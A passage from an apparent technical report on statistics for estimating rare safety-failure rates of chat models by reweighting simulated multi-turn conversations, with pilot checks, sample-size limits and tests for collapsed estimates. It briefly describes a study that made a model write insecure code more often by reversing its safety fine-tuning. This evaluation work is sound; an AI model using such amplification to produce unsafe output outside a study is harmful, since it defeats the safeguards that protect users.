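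The best simulator's users refined their requests in 40.9% of conversations with the matchmaker, which gives a lower bound of practically zero on the variance of its weights. The weights could still vary, because the bound reflects only differences in this one feature. In WildChat's chatbot conversations, 48.4% of real users refined their requests, compared with 30.2% of users from a simulator that tracks the user's state, so the variance is at least 0.16. For an off-the-shelf model given only a written scenario, the share was 17.8%, so the variance is at least 0.64.

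### Log-ratios from training runs

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning also calculate likelihood ratios over long texts. Their figures show roughly how much two versions of the same model can differ, although they come from training rather than safety estimation, and an evaluator might compare different distributions.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a model attempt a problem, gave it a written critique and let it try again. They compared the probability of the second answer with and without the first attempt and the critique in the prompt. On problems from AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, the log-ratio averaged 142 per answer and 0.129 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.551 across tokens. The average of $\log(p/q)$ under $q$ cannot be positive, so these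 figures must be either absolute values or logs of the inverted ratio. In either case, a typical weight is around $e^{-142}$, or 10⁻⁶².

If the token log-ratios were roughly normal, a standard deviation of 0.551 would mean a second moment of about $e^{0.30} \approx 1.35$ per token. A single token would then increase the variance about as much as a whole turn does in the running example. The averages imply answers of about 1,100 tokens. This is an extreme comparison, because the critique contains hints about how to correct the answer. But an evaluator who adds an instruction to the model's prompt to make failures more common creates the same kind of mismatch, since both cases compare one model with and without text that changes what it writes.

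Song and colleagues got better training results by dropping the importance weights than by using them in full or clipping them. Someone estimating a failure rate can't drop the weights, because the unweighted average is the failure rate under $q$.

Even successive versions of a model can differ enough to cause trouble. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine in at most three turns. The ratios compare the current model with the slightly older version that generated the text. Midway through training, their distribution had heavy tails, though the paper doesn't report its variance. In a run that failed, most of the tokens whose ratios went beyond the permitted range were formatting symbols, such as angle brackets,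 rather than content words. Much of the variance in a safety estimate could likewise come from tokens that have nothing to do with harm.

Their turn-level ratio also differs from the $\rho_t$ of the growth formula because they take the geometric mean of the token ratios, to make turns of different lengths comparable. For a turn of $L$ tokens, this mean equals $\rho_t^{1/L}$, so it must be raised to the power $L$ to recover $\rho_t$. In a turn of 500 tokens, for example, a mean of 1.01 corresponds to $\rho_t = 1.01^{500} \approx 145$.

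None of this work estimates the probability of a rare failure over many turns. The direct measurements by Tennenholtz and colleagues cover at most five turns of shopping conversations, Angell and colleagues tested single replies, and the health-coaching study treated each turn as a separate decision. No one has measured how $M$ behaves over twenty or fifty turns in conversations where a model's safeguards eventually fail, so anyone planning such an estimate has to measure the ratios for their own $p$ and $q$.

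### Measuring the ratios on a pilot sample

A pilot is a small batch of conversations from $q$. They should be as long as those in the planned study, since the growth at two turns may say little about the growth at five. If only the model differs, the evaluator saves the log-probability of each token as the sampling model generates it, and then has the target model score the same text. Adding up the differences over the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ of a reply gives

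$$\log \rho_t = \sum_{\ell} \left[\log p(y_\ell \mid c_t^{p}, y_{<\ell}) - \log q(y_\ell \mid c_t^{q}, y_{<\ell})\right],$$

where $c_t^{p}$ and $c_t^{q}$ are the exact contexts that the two models receive at turn $t$. The sum includes the token that ends the reply, because stopping there was also a choice. If the model reasons before it answers, the sum includes the reasoning as well, which may be much longer than the visible reply.

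Software for long conversations often shortens or summarises the history before passing it to the model, but Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTPO* that training code commonly recomputes the probabilities with the full history. The denominator is then no longer the probability with which the model produced the text, so the ratio is wrong. The error gets worse in later turns, as the omitted part of the history grows. They fix this by recording the exact context and the log-probabilities during sampling. For a safety estimate, the target model should likewise receive the context it would have in deployment, including its own system prompt and any shortening of the history.

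The evaluator can also measure numerical noise by scoring the pilot under $q$ a second time, with the software that scores $p$. The log-ratios between the two sets of $q$ scores should all be zero, so any spread comes from rounding differences of the kind Qi and colleagues found. The evaluator can compare this spread with that of the real ratios.

If the simulated users differ from the real ones, a classifier can estimate the user part of $\rho_t$ even though the probabilities of real people's messages are missing. The evaluator collects real histories, has the simulator write the next message for each one, and trains the classifier to distinguish these messages from the ones people actually wrote. With equal numbers of both and well-calibrated probabilities, the classifier's odds that a message is real are the estimate. If these ratios vary less than the lower bound from simple counts allows,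 the classifier has missed some of the difference between real and simulated messages.

The evaluator then calculates four numbers for each turn, across all the conversations in the pilot:

- The mean of $\log \rho_t$ shows how fast a typical weight shrinks. A clearly positive value indicates a mistake, such as swapped models.
- The variance of $\log \rho_t$ shows how widely the weights spread around that trend.
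- The mean of $\rho_t$ should be close to 1.
- The mean of $\rho_t^2$ estimates $M$ for that turn.

Because $M$ may depend on the history, the evaluator should also calculate the mean of $W_t^2$ after each turn and see how much it grows from one turn to the next. Conversations that have ended stay in this calculation with their final weight, because dropping them would change the population between turns.

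A pilot of ordinary size gives a reasonable estimate of $M$ but a poor forecast of the second moment over long conversations. In the running example, 400 conversations would typically give a 95% interval of about 1.24 to 1.48 for $M$ at a single turn. Raised to the fiftieth power, these limits become 47,000 and 330 million, while the true second moment is 4.75 million. If all fifty turns behave alike, the evaluator can pool their 20,000 ratios, which narrows the forecast to between about 2.6 and 8.7 million.

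Rare messages with large ratios are harder to deal with. Suppose that at some turn real users send a certain message 1% of the time, the simulator sends it 0.01% of the time, and they otherwise behave alike. The ratio for this message is 100, and $M$ is about 1.98. But 96% of pilots with 400 conversations would not contain the message at that turn, and their estimate of $M$ would be 0.98. $M$ is never below 1, but ordinary variation in the other ratios would hide the shortfall. The mean of $\rho_t$ would be 0.99, which would not raise suspicion either.

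Sampling from the target helps here, because the average squared ratio under $q$ equals the average plain ratio under $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\rho_t^2 \mid h_{t-1}] = \sum_x \frac{p(x \mid h_{t-1})^2}{q(x \mid h_{t-1})} = \mathbb{E}_p[\rho_t \mid h_{t-1}].$$

In the running example, real users produce the ratio 1.6 in 80% of turns and 0.4 in 20%, which averages to 1.36 as before. In the rare-message example, 400 draws from real users would contain the message about four times, enough to show that $M$ is near 2. If only the model differs, this check is easy to run. The evaluator has the target model write its own reply to each history in the pilot, scores that reply under both models and averages the ratios. If the average is well above the mean of $\rho_t^2$ from the original pilot, some of the largest ratios were missing from that pilot, and the higher figure is safer for planning.

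## Working out the longest history a sample can support

A pilot's estimate of $M$ leads directly to a limit on conversation length. If the turns are alike and independent, the second moment of the weights after $T$ turns is $M^T$. For an outcome unrelated to the weights, $n$ weighted conversations are then about as precise as $n/M^T$ unweighted ones. To keep this effective size at $m$ or above, the history can have at most

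$$T_{\max} = \frac{\ln(n/m)}{\ln M}$$

turns, rounded down. In the running example, where $M = 1.36$, 10,000 conversations and $m = 100$ give 14 turns. A million conversations give 29. Length grows only with the logarithm of the budget, so a sample ten times larger supports seven or eight more turns, and doubling the sample adds about two.

Small errors in $M$ affect the limit more than the size of the sample does. The 400-conversation pilot described earlier put $M$ between 1.24 and 1.48, and over that range the limit for 10,000 conversations falls from 21 turns to 11. It is safer to plan with $M = 1.48$.

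If the second moment's growth rate changes from turn to turn, the limit is the longest $T$ at which the measured $\mathbb{E}_q[W_T^2]$ is still below $n/m$. For the standard simulator of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the second moment is 6.14 at five turns, so 1,000 conversations have an effective size of about 163. If a sixth turn multiplied the second moment by 2.18, as the fifth did, the effective size would drop to about 75. The limit would therefore be five turns if the minimum effective size is $m = 100$.

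### How much drift each turn may have

The same formula can start from the length. Someone who needs $T$ turns can afford a per-turn second moment of at most

$$M \le (n/m)^{1/T}.$$

If the analyst is willing to lose nine-tenths of the sample, $\mathbb{E}_q[W_T^2]$ must stay under 10. This requires $M$ to be below 1.26 for ten-turn conversations and below 1.047 for fifty-turn ones. In the running example, where real users press in 20% of turns, a simulator could press in up to about 45% of turns if conversations lasted ten turns, but only about 30% if they lasted fifty.

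If only the model differs, the allowance has to cover every token. Fifty replies of 500 tokens make 25,000 tokens, which allows a second moment of about 1.00009 per token. Turns don't have to share the allowance equally, because for independent turns it limits only the sum of the logs of their second moments. The rare message in the pilot example, with $M \approx 1.98$ at a single turn, would use 30% of the allowance.

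Drift can be this small in at least one setting. Tennenholtz and colleagues report a drift of about 0.01 per turn for their best simulator, with variance growing almost linearly over conversations of up to six turns. At that rate, the second moment would not reach 10 until about turn 231, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond their measurements and is probably optimistic.

### The sample size at which estimates start to work

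The variance is not the only basis for a sample size. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that, under a condition on the log-weights, the sample needed is roughly

$$n \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big).$$

The order of $p$ and $q$ matters here. The earlier figure of 0.223 was $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average log-weight of conversations drawn from the target. In the running example it is

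$$0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.193$$

per turn, which gives about 47 conversations at 20 turns and about 15,000 at 50. The variance rule gives 469 and 4.75 million for an effective size of just one.

If conversations with weight $w$ make up a share $s$ of real conversations, they make up a share $s/w$ of simulated ones, so a sample of $n$ simulated conversations contains about $ns/w$ of them. The sample therefore misses most of what real users do unless $n$ is at least comparable to the weight of a typical real conversation. The log of that weight is about $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so the required $n$ grows roughly exponentially with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.

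The theorem itself is more precise. Let $L = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, let $A$ be the failure and let $P(A)$ be its rate under $p$. With $n = e^{L+t}$ conversations, the average absolute error of the plain estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{P(A)}\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\nolimits_p\!\left(\ln W_T > L + t/2\right)}\right).$$

With only $n = e^{L-t}$ conversations, the average weight, which should be 1, reaches $1-\delta$ with probability at most

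$$e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr_p\!\left(\ln W_T \le L - t/2\right)}{1-\delta}.$$

Both bounds are useful only if the log-weight of a real conversation is usually close to $L$. At fifty turns in the running example, $L$ is 9.6 and the standard deviation of the log-weight under $p$ is 3.9. The threshold is about 300 conversations at one standard deviation below $L$ and about 770,000 at one above. As conversations get longer, the standard deviation shrinks relative to $L$, but the corresponding range of sample sizes gets wider.

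*Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) uses a case in which the log-weights take only two values to show that the upper bound can be very loose when they are not concentrated. For example, suppose a simulator reproduces 90% of real conversations well but produces the other 10% too rarely, by a factor of $e^{40}$. The KL divergence is just under 4, which suggests a sample of about 50. But even a billion simulated conversations would almost certainly include none from that 10%, and if all the failures occur in it, the estimate would be zero.

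Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for the self-normalised estimate. If the sample is too small, there is an event whose estimated probability is almost always exactly 1, whatever its true probability. In the running example, the true probability that a real user presses at least 12 times in fifty turns is 29%. But in about 99 out of 100 samples of 300 simulated conversations, every user presses at least 12 times, so the self-normalised estimate is 100% regardless of the weights.

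### Why the KL and variance rules differ

The variance rule uses the ordinary average of the weight over real conversations, since $\mathbb{E}_q[W_T^2] = \mathbb{E}_p[W_T]$. The KL rule averages the log of the weight and then takes the exponential, which gives the geometric mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the gap between them grows as the weights spread out.

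So the KL rule gives the order of magnitude of the sample size at which estimates stop being almost always far too low, but estimates at that size may still be inaccurate. At fifty turns, a sample of 15,000 would probably still miss the users who rarely press, and they are behind most real conversations. The variance rule gives the size of the error bars, including the effect of occasional very large weights.

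In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove when the plain estimate converges to the truth as the problem gets harder. In the simplest case, where the estimate is just the average weight, it converges if and only if $W_T/n$ goes to zero for conversations drawn from the target. Their proof is for continuous variables, but it uses only likelihood ratios, so it also holds for text. In practice, $n$ should be much larger than the weight of nearly every real conversation. At fifty turns in the running example, 58% of real conversations have weights above 15,000, 10% above a million, and 5% above 4.75 million.

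The KL theorem's explicit bounds are poor for planning. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to optimise them, and Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond exponential tilting* that the guaranteed error falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the variance formula. With 136 billion fifty-turn conversations ($t = 16$), the theorem guarantees that the expected distance of the average weight from 1 is at most 0.29, while the variance formula guarantees at most 0.006.

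The variance formula is not useful when the variance is infinite, as it is in the running example with no cap on length and an average of five turns. The KL divergence in that case is only 0.96. For such cases, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ as a necessary sample size, and *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) derives error bounds from other divergences that can be finite when chi-squared is not. In the running example, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is only 2.6, which is not a usable sample size because the log-weight varies by more than its mean, so the condition of the 2016 paper's theorem fails.

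A large variance does not always mean a bad estimate. In *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, Choi and Glynn (2025) consider an event that can happen in two ways, one far more likely than the other. A sampler designed for the likelier way can have infinite variance because it undersamples the other, yet still give a good estimate in practice because the other way contributes almost nothing to the total. Comparing variances alone would favor direct sampling, even though it might not produce the event at all at a practical sample size.

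The opposite mistake is to choose a sampler by its KL divergence and assume that the variance is small too. Beh and colleagues study the probability that a normal variable exceeds a high threshold. The normal sampler with the smallest KL divergence has an $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ that settles at about 1.5 as the event becomes rarer, but its estimate has infinite variance. They conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once there are enough samples for both methods to work. Angell and colleagues choose their unsafe model by a KL criterion, so a good score on that criterion does not by itself rule out a large variance.

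### What matters for a rare failure

The calculations so far treat all conversations alike. For a rare failure, the error has to be small compared with the failure rate. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, counts an estimate as good only if its error is within a chosen fraction of the true probability. When the failure is rare, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but fails this test.

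The right measure is the relative variance, which is the variance of one weighted outcome divided by the squared failure rate:

$$R_A = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[W_T^2\,\mathbf{1}_A]}{P(A)^2} - 1.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 for a failing conversation and 0 otherwise. The relative standard error of the plain estimate is $\sqrt{R_A/n}$. Li and colleagues identify $R_A$ with the chi-squared divergence between $q$ and the target distribution restricted to failures. $R_A$ does not depend on the weights of harmless conversations.

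Moving one factor of $W_T$ into the average gives a more convenient form:

$$R_A = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[W_T \mid A]}{P(A)} - 1.$$

For direct sampling every weight is 1, so the relative variance is $1/P(A) - 1$. Reweighting therefore has lower variance than direct sampling with the same number of conversations exactly when real failing conversations have an average weight below 1. This means the simulator has to make the real failures more common, as measured by that average.

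Two kinds of model failure in five-turn conversations show how much this matters. One occurs when the user presses at every turn, and the other occurs in 1% of conversations whatever the user does.

| | Pressing at every turn | 1% failure unrelated to pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate among real users | 0.032% | 1% |
| Average weight of a real failure | 0.010 | 4.65 |
| Relative variance, reweighted | 31 | 464 |
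| Relative variance, direct sampling | 3,124 | 99 |
| Conversations for 10% error, reweighted | 3,100 | 46,400 |
| Conversations for 10% error, direct | 312,400 | 9,900 |

Both columns use the same simulator, conversations and weights, and have the same overall second moment of 4.65. Reweighting cuts the number of conversations needed by a factor of 100 for the failure that depends on pressing, but raises it almost fivefold for the unrelated failure. An analyst who looked only at the spread of the weights could not distinguish these cases.

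For a failure unrelated to the weights, $m$ should be the number of direct samples needed for the wanted precision, about $100/P(A)$ for a 10% relative error. With a million conversations and a failure with probability 1%, $m$ is 10,000 and the length limit is 14 turns. Setting $m = 100$ would give a limit of 29 turns, but an effective size of 100 would contain only one such failure on average.

For the failure that requires pressing at every turn, $R_A = 2^T - 1$. A million simulated conversations are then enough to estimate the failure rate at 13 turns with a relative error of 9%, even though that rate is about 8 in 10 billion. The error is this small because the simulator reaches the failure once in 8,192 conversations and every failing conversation has the same weight.

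The KL rule also has a failure-specific version. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that it should use the divergence from the target restricted to failures, again provided that the log-weights are concentrated. For pressing at every turn, the threshold is 32 simulated conversations, compared with 3,125 for direct sampling. For the unrelated failure, it is 262, compared with 100 for direct sampling. Both rules lead to the same choice of method in each case.

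Beh and colleagues prove that the estimate converges only if the expected number of failures in the sample grows without limit, but that this growth does not guarantee convergence. Suppose the unrelated 1% failure occurs in fifty-turn conversations. A sample of a million simulated conversations contains about 10,000 failures. However, 58% of real failures happen when the user presses ten times or fewer, and 89% of samples of that size contain no such failure.

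In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found a related difference between failures. They made insecure code more common by reversing the change that safety fine-tuning had made to a model's token probabilities, then reweighted the results. On short expressions, where the failure takes a single form, reweighting was more accurate than their alternative, which extrapolates the failure rate from its slope. On longer functions, the failure takes several forms, some of which the altered model did not always reproduce, and the reweighted estimate was sometimes far from the true rate. These tests used single completions. A long chat usually has more ways to reach the same failure, and a simulator may cover only some of them.

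### When an estimate is useless

Whether an estimate is worth having depends on the alternative. If it is possible to sample from $p$, as when both models can talk to the same simulator, the alternative is to spend the same money on direct samples. Let $c$ be the cost of a weighted conversation divided by the cost of a direct one, including the cost of scoring it under both models and judging whether it failed. The weighted estimate is useless if

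$$c\,R_A \ge \frac{1}{P(A)} - 1.$$

For a rare failure, this condition is nearly equivalent to $c\,\mathbb{E}_p[W_T \mid A] \ge 1$. Reweighting would still be worthwhile for the five-turn pressing failure if each weighted conversation took up to 100 times the resources of a direct one. For the unrelated failure, it isn't worthwhile at any length when both take equal resources, because the average weight of a real failure is $1.36^T$.

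Another advantage of direct sampling is that it gives an upper limit on the failure rate even when it finds no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues note that 2,000 completions from their fine-tuned model typically contain none. That result is not enough to estimate the rate, but it gives an upper limit of about 0.15% at 95% confidence. A near-zero weighted estimate gives no such limit if the sample could have missed the conversations with the largest weights.

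Sometimes only logs exist, for example when the target is a group of users whom nobody can yet observe. Direct sampling is then not an option, and an estimate that would lose to it may still be worth having. The natural comparison is with a report of zero, which always has a relative error of 100%. The weighted estimate has a mean squared relative error of $R_A/n$, so it is useless if

$$R_A \ge n.$$

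This is a minimum standard. Someone who has to decide whether a rate exceeds a limit needs an error smaller than the distance to that limit. For a failure unrelated to pressing, the running example gives these maximum lengths in turns:

| Logged conversations | Failure rate | Error below 100% | Error below 50% | Error below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 14 | 10 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 29 | 25 | 14 |
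| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 14 | 10 | none |

The top and bottom rows match because the result depends only on the product of sample size and failure rate, which is 100 in both. "None" means that the sample can't support even one turn of reweighting.

Beyond these lengths, the estimates are usually too low. Choi and Glynn show that, for events that depend on a sum of many independent steps, an estimate from too small a sample is either zero or close to the probability of a smaller event, consisting of only the cases the sample can reach. A safety estimate with this error makes the model look safer than it is. If the logs run to fifty turns and the limit is 14, the analyst can still estimate how often the model fails within the first 14 turns, using only the ratios from those turns.

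## Checking whether a finished estimate has collapsed

A collapse is hard to detect from the sampled conversations, their outcomes and their weights, because the conversations that would reveal it are missing from the sample. In the running example at fifty turns, conversations with at most 13 pressing turns carry 89% of the total expected weight, but the simulator produces one only about once in 2,100 attempts. With 1,000 simulated conversations, about 63% of runs contain none of them. The mean weight in those runs averages 0.11, although its expected value over all runs is 1. In the other 37% of runs it averages about 2.5, which keeps the method unbiased, but an analyst has only one run, probably one with a low mean weight.

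The apparent uncertainty shrinks too. With 1,000 conversations, the true standard error of the mean weight is 69, but in a run without any of the heavily weighted conversations, the standard error calculated from the sample is about 0.06. A collapsed estimate is therefore usually too low and has a small error bar. If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations whatever the user does, a typical run of 1,000 contains ten failures, but the estimated rate is roughly 0.002%.

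A simulation in QuantEcon's *Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process*, an economics lecture with code, has the same problem. It averages 10,000 products of likelihood ratios, each product with a true mean of 1. The average was 0.98 with one factor per product and 0.60 with ten. Over 1,000 repetitions at each length, the median estimate fell steadily as the products grew to 20 factors, the longest tested.

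### The mean weight

The quickest check is to compare the mean weight with 1:

$$\bar W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i.$$

A mean weight far below 1 usually indicates collapse. A mean far above 1 indicates either a few very heavy conversations or a mistake in the ratios, such as scoring the two models on different contexts.

A mean weight close to 1 is only weak evidence that a failure estimate is sound. As with the rare message in the pilot example, a sample can miss the 1% of conversations that matter and still have a mean of about 0.99.

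The check also fails for a sampler that covers only failures. The expected mean weight equals the probability under $p$ of everything the sampler can produce, which here is the failure rate. A perfect sampler of this kind draws failing conversations in proportion to their probability under $p$. If the failure rate is 0.1%, every weight is 0.001, so the mean weight is far below the usual 1 even though the plain estimate is exactly right. A sampler that mostly produces failures has a milder version of the problem. Its expected mean weight is 1, but most of that comes from harmless conversations that it rarely draws and that the failure estimate does not need.

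### The share of the largest weight

The next number is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to the heaviest conversation:

$$Q_n = \frac{\max_i W_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed this check because they distrust checks based on the estimated variance. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated variance has probably fallen below the tolerance, whatever the problem. No such limit holds across all problems for the sample size that an accurate estimate needs, so a small estimated variance does not prove that an estimate is accurate. The theorem has no practical use, since its bound on the sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1. But they give an example much like a 100-turn chat, with a yes-or-no event that has probability 0.5 per step under the sampling distribution and 0.7 under the target. The estimated standard error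 stayed fairly small even at sample sizes where the estimate had not converged, while the largest weight's share revealed the problem.

Their criterion is the average of $Q_n$ over repeated simulations, and they suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. A reviewer who has only one finished sample of 10,000 conversations can split it into ten equal batches, compute $Q_n$ for each, and average the results. This average estimates the criterion for samples of 1,000.

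If one simulation holds a large share of the total weight, that is a clear warning. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. The project takes about 18 days on average. Each simulation's weight is a product of ten ratios, one per task. When Owen simulated the project with every task four times as long on average, one of the 10,000 simulations held 43% of the total weight.

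A small largest share can be misleading, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show with a counterexample. Suppose the simulator chooses evenly among a vast number of scripts, while real users follow one particular script half the time and otherwise choose evenly too. If a sample misses that script, its weights all equal about 0.5, and the largest share is $1/n$, the smallest possible value. The mean weight would reveal the problem here, because it should be close to 1. But if real users followed that script only 1% of the time, the mean would be about 0.99, which would look normal.

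Reports sometimes give the proportion of weights that reached a cap, but this doesn't show the largest weight's share of the total. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, at most 0.29% of the ratios exceeded the cap of 50, which is about one of the study's 350 turns. If the 350 weights average 1, a single weight of 50 is a seventh of their total.

### Effective sample size

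The effective sample size takes all the weights into account:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

It equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the rule to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and a 1994 paper by Kong, Liu and Wong. Kong started from a sensible definition, which is $n$ times the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimate. Neither variance is usually known, so he approximated the ratio as

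$$\mathrm{ESS} \approx \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}_q(W)},$$

the $n/M^T$ of the length formula. Replacing the variance with its value in the sample gives the formula above.

Elvira and colleagues object that this derivation leaves out the bias of the self-normalised estimate, relies on two Taylor approximations without a guarantee that the remainder is small, and drops the outcome $f$ altogether. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged the missing guarantee but considered dropping $f$ an advantage, because the same number then applies to every outcome. However, that number can be misleading. For example, if $p$ and $q$ are identical, 1,000 conversations have an effective sample size of 1,000, but they will almost certainly contain no cases of a failure with probability one in 100,000.

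The formula also can't return less than 1, because the square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The quantity it approximates can be less than 1. For 1,000 fifty-turn conversations in the running example, $n/M^T$ is 0.0002.

A further check looks at the shape of the tail. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest weights. The fitted shape parameter $\hat k$ is larger for heavier tails, and a value above 1/2 suggests infinite variance, in which case the ordinary effective sample size is highly unreliable. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the current rule for the method, which is to trust its smoothed estimate only if

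$$\hat k < \min\left(1 - \frac{1}{\log_{10} n},\; 0.7\right).$$

For 1,000 conversations, the limit for $\hat k$ is 0.67. The fifty-turn weights are bounded and have finite variance, but in a sample of 1,000 their tail falls so slowly that $\hat k$ would probably be well above 1. Like the other checks, $\hat k$ can't detect a group of conversations that the sample missed entirely.

### The same check on the failures alone

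For a failure rate, the more relevant number is the effective sample size of the failing conversations:

$$\mathrm{ESS}_A = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2 f_i}.$$

Elvira and colleagues propose a version of this for any outcome. For the plain estimate, the relative standard error is $\sqrt{1/\mathrm{ESS}_A - 1/n}$, so a 10% error requires an $\mathrm{ESS}_A$ of about 100.

The overall and failure-only effective sample sizes can differ greatly. A sample of 1,000 five-turn conversations has an overall effective size of about 215. In about 31 of these conversations, the user presses at every turn. Those conversations all have the same weight, so $\mathrm{ESS}_A$ is 31 for a failure that requires pressing at every turn. For the 1% failure unrelated to pressing, $\mathrm{ESS}_A$ is about 2.

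A good failure estimate can also come with a very low overall effective sample size. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) estimated the 1% upper tail of a normal distribution from 40 draws centred on the tail's edge. The typical error was 0.26 percentage points, compared with 1.57 for direct sampling. The same weights gave a typical error of over 200 percentage points for the other 99% of the distribution. By the formula $n/(1+\mathrm{Var}_q(W))$, the overall effective sample size was about 0.2. It was this low because the sampler draws ordinary values too rarely, but those values contribute nothing to the tail estimate.

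Owen's project example had a similar result. Owen ran 200,000 simulations, lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project. The overall effective size was 7,470, and that many direct simulations would produce about 0.25 overruns on average. But the estimated overrun probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ had a standard error of about 1%, and direct simulation would have needed around 240 million runs to match that precision.

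$\mathrm{ESS}_A$ is undefined if the sample contains no failures. Beh and colleagues point out that when the expected number of failures in the sample is $c$, the estimate is exactly zero with probability about $e^{-c}$, or 37% for $c = 1$. A high $\mathrm{ESS}_A$ can also be misleading, because the failures in the sample may have nearly equal weights even if the simulator misses the most common route to the failure.

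### The running estimate

The reviewer can then plot the estimate as conversations accumulate:

$$\hat\mu_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} W_i f_i, \qquad m = 1, \dots, n.$$

A stable curve fluctuates less and less as conversations are added, while an unstable one declines slowly, jumps when a failure with a large weight arrives, and declines again. If the conversations are independent, their order is arbitrary, so it's worth plotting the curve for several random orders to see whether one or two conversations cause all the jumps.

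A running estimate may look flat only because no conversation with a large weight has been sampled yet. In the blog post *importance sampling with infinite variance*, a reply to Chatterjee and Diaconis, Xi'an plotted 250 running estimates of 100,000 draws each for one of their examples. Several curves jumped sharply late in the run. In a harder example, the true mean was outside the range of all the estimates, and both the largest weight's share and the effective sample size could look fine just before a jump.

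### Plotting the checks by turn count

These numbers are all more informative when the reviewer calculates them after every turn, using $W_t$ in place of $W_T$. As in the pilot, conversations that have ended keep their final weight. The table shows the results at four lengths for the running example, using a representative sample of 1,000 conversations. In this sample, each number of pressing turns occurs as often as expected, rounded to a whole number of conversations.

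| Turns | Mean weight | Largest share | Effective sample size | $n/M^T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1% | 215 | 215 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 11% | 46 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 24% | 13 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 50% | 3.5 | 0.0002 |

If the turns are alike and independent, the effective sample size should fall in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Here it follows the line to ten turns and then levels off, because the sample no longer contains the conversations that would lower it. The falling mean weight helps to rule out the alternative explanation that the later turns add little variance, because the mean would stop changing if $p$ and $q$ had become identical.

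The plot can also lead a reader to reject a usable estimate. When all the failures happen by turn five, a collapse at turn 20 matters only if the estimate uses weights from later turns.

### What self-normalising changes

The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight, not by $n$:

$$\hat\mu_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i W_i f_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

It always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the plain estimate can exceed 1. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, one failing fifty-turn conversation with ten pressing turns would raise the plain estimate above 15, or 1,500%.

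The price of staying in range is bias. Hesterberg gives a large-sample formula for it, which for a failure $A$ becomes

$$\text{relative bias} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[W_T] - \mathbb{E}_p[W_T \mid A]}{n}.$$

The estimate is too high on average if real failures have below-average weights, which happens when the simulator makes failures more common. For the failure that requires pressing in all five turns, the bias with 1,000 conversations is only about 0.5% of the failure rate.

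This formula no longer applies after a collapse. If one history has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to 1 if that history failed and close to 0 if it did not. If the true failure rate is 1% and failure is unrelated to the weights, about 99 runs in 100 give a rate near zero and the other gives a rate near 100%. Both are possible failure rates, so neither looks wrong. Dividing by the total weight also hides a low mean weight, so the reviewer should ask for the weights before normalisation.

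Self-normalising can make estimates of rare failures less accurate, even when the sample is large enough. In Hesterberg's tail example, it increased the typical error from 0.26 to about 2 percentage points, worse than direct sampling, because the denominator depends on ordinary values that the sampler rarely draws. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) calls this a fundamental limit on accuracy, since even an ideal sampler leaves the self-normalised estimate with some variance but would reduce the plain estimate's variance to zero. The variance bound that Owen gives implies a relative standard error of at least about $2/\sqrt{n}$ for a rare failure, or 6% with 1,000 conversations. Hesterberg recommends the plain estimate for small probabilities. For most other quantities, he prefers a regression estimate, which corrects the plain one according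 to how far the mean weight is from 1.

### Why confidence intervals are too narrow

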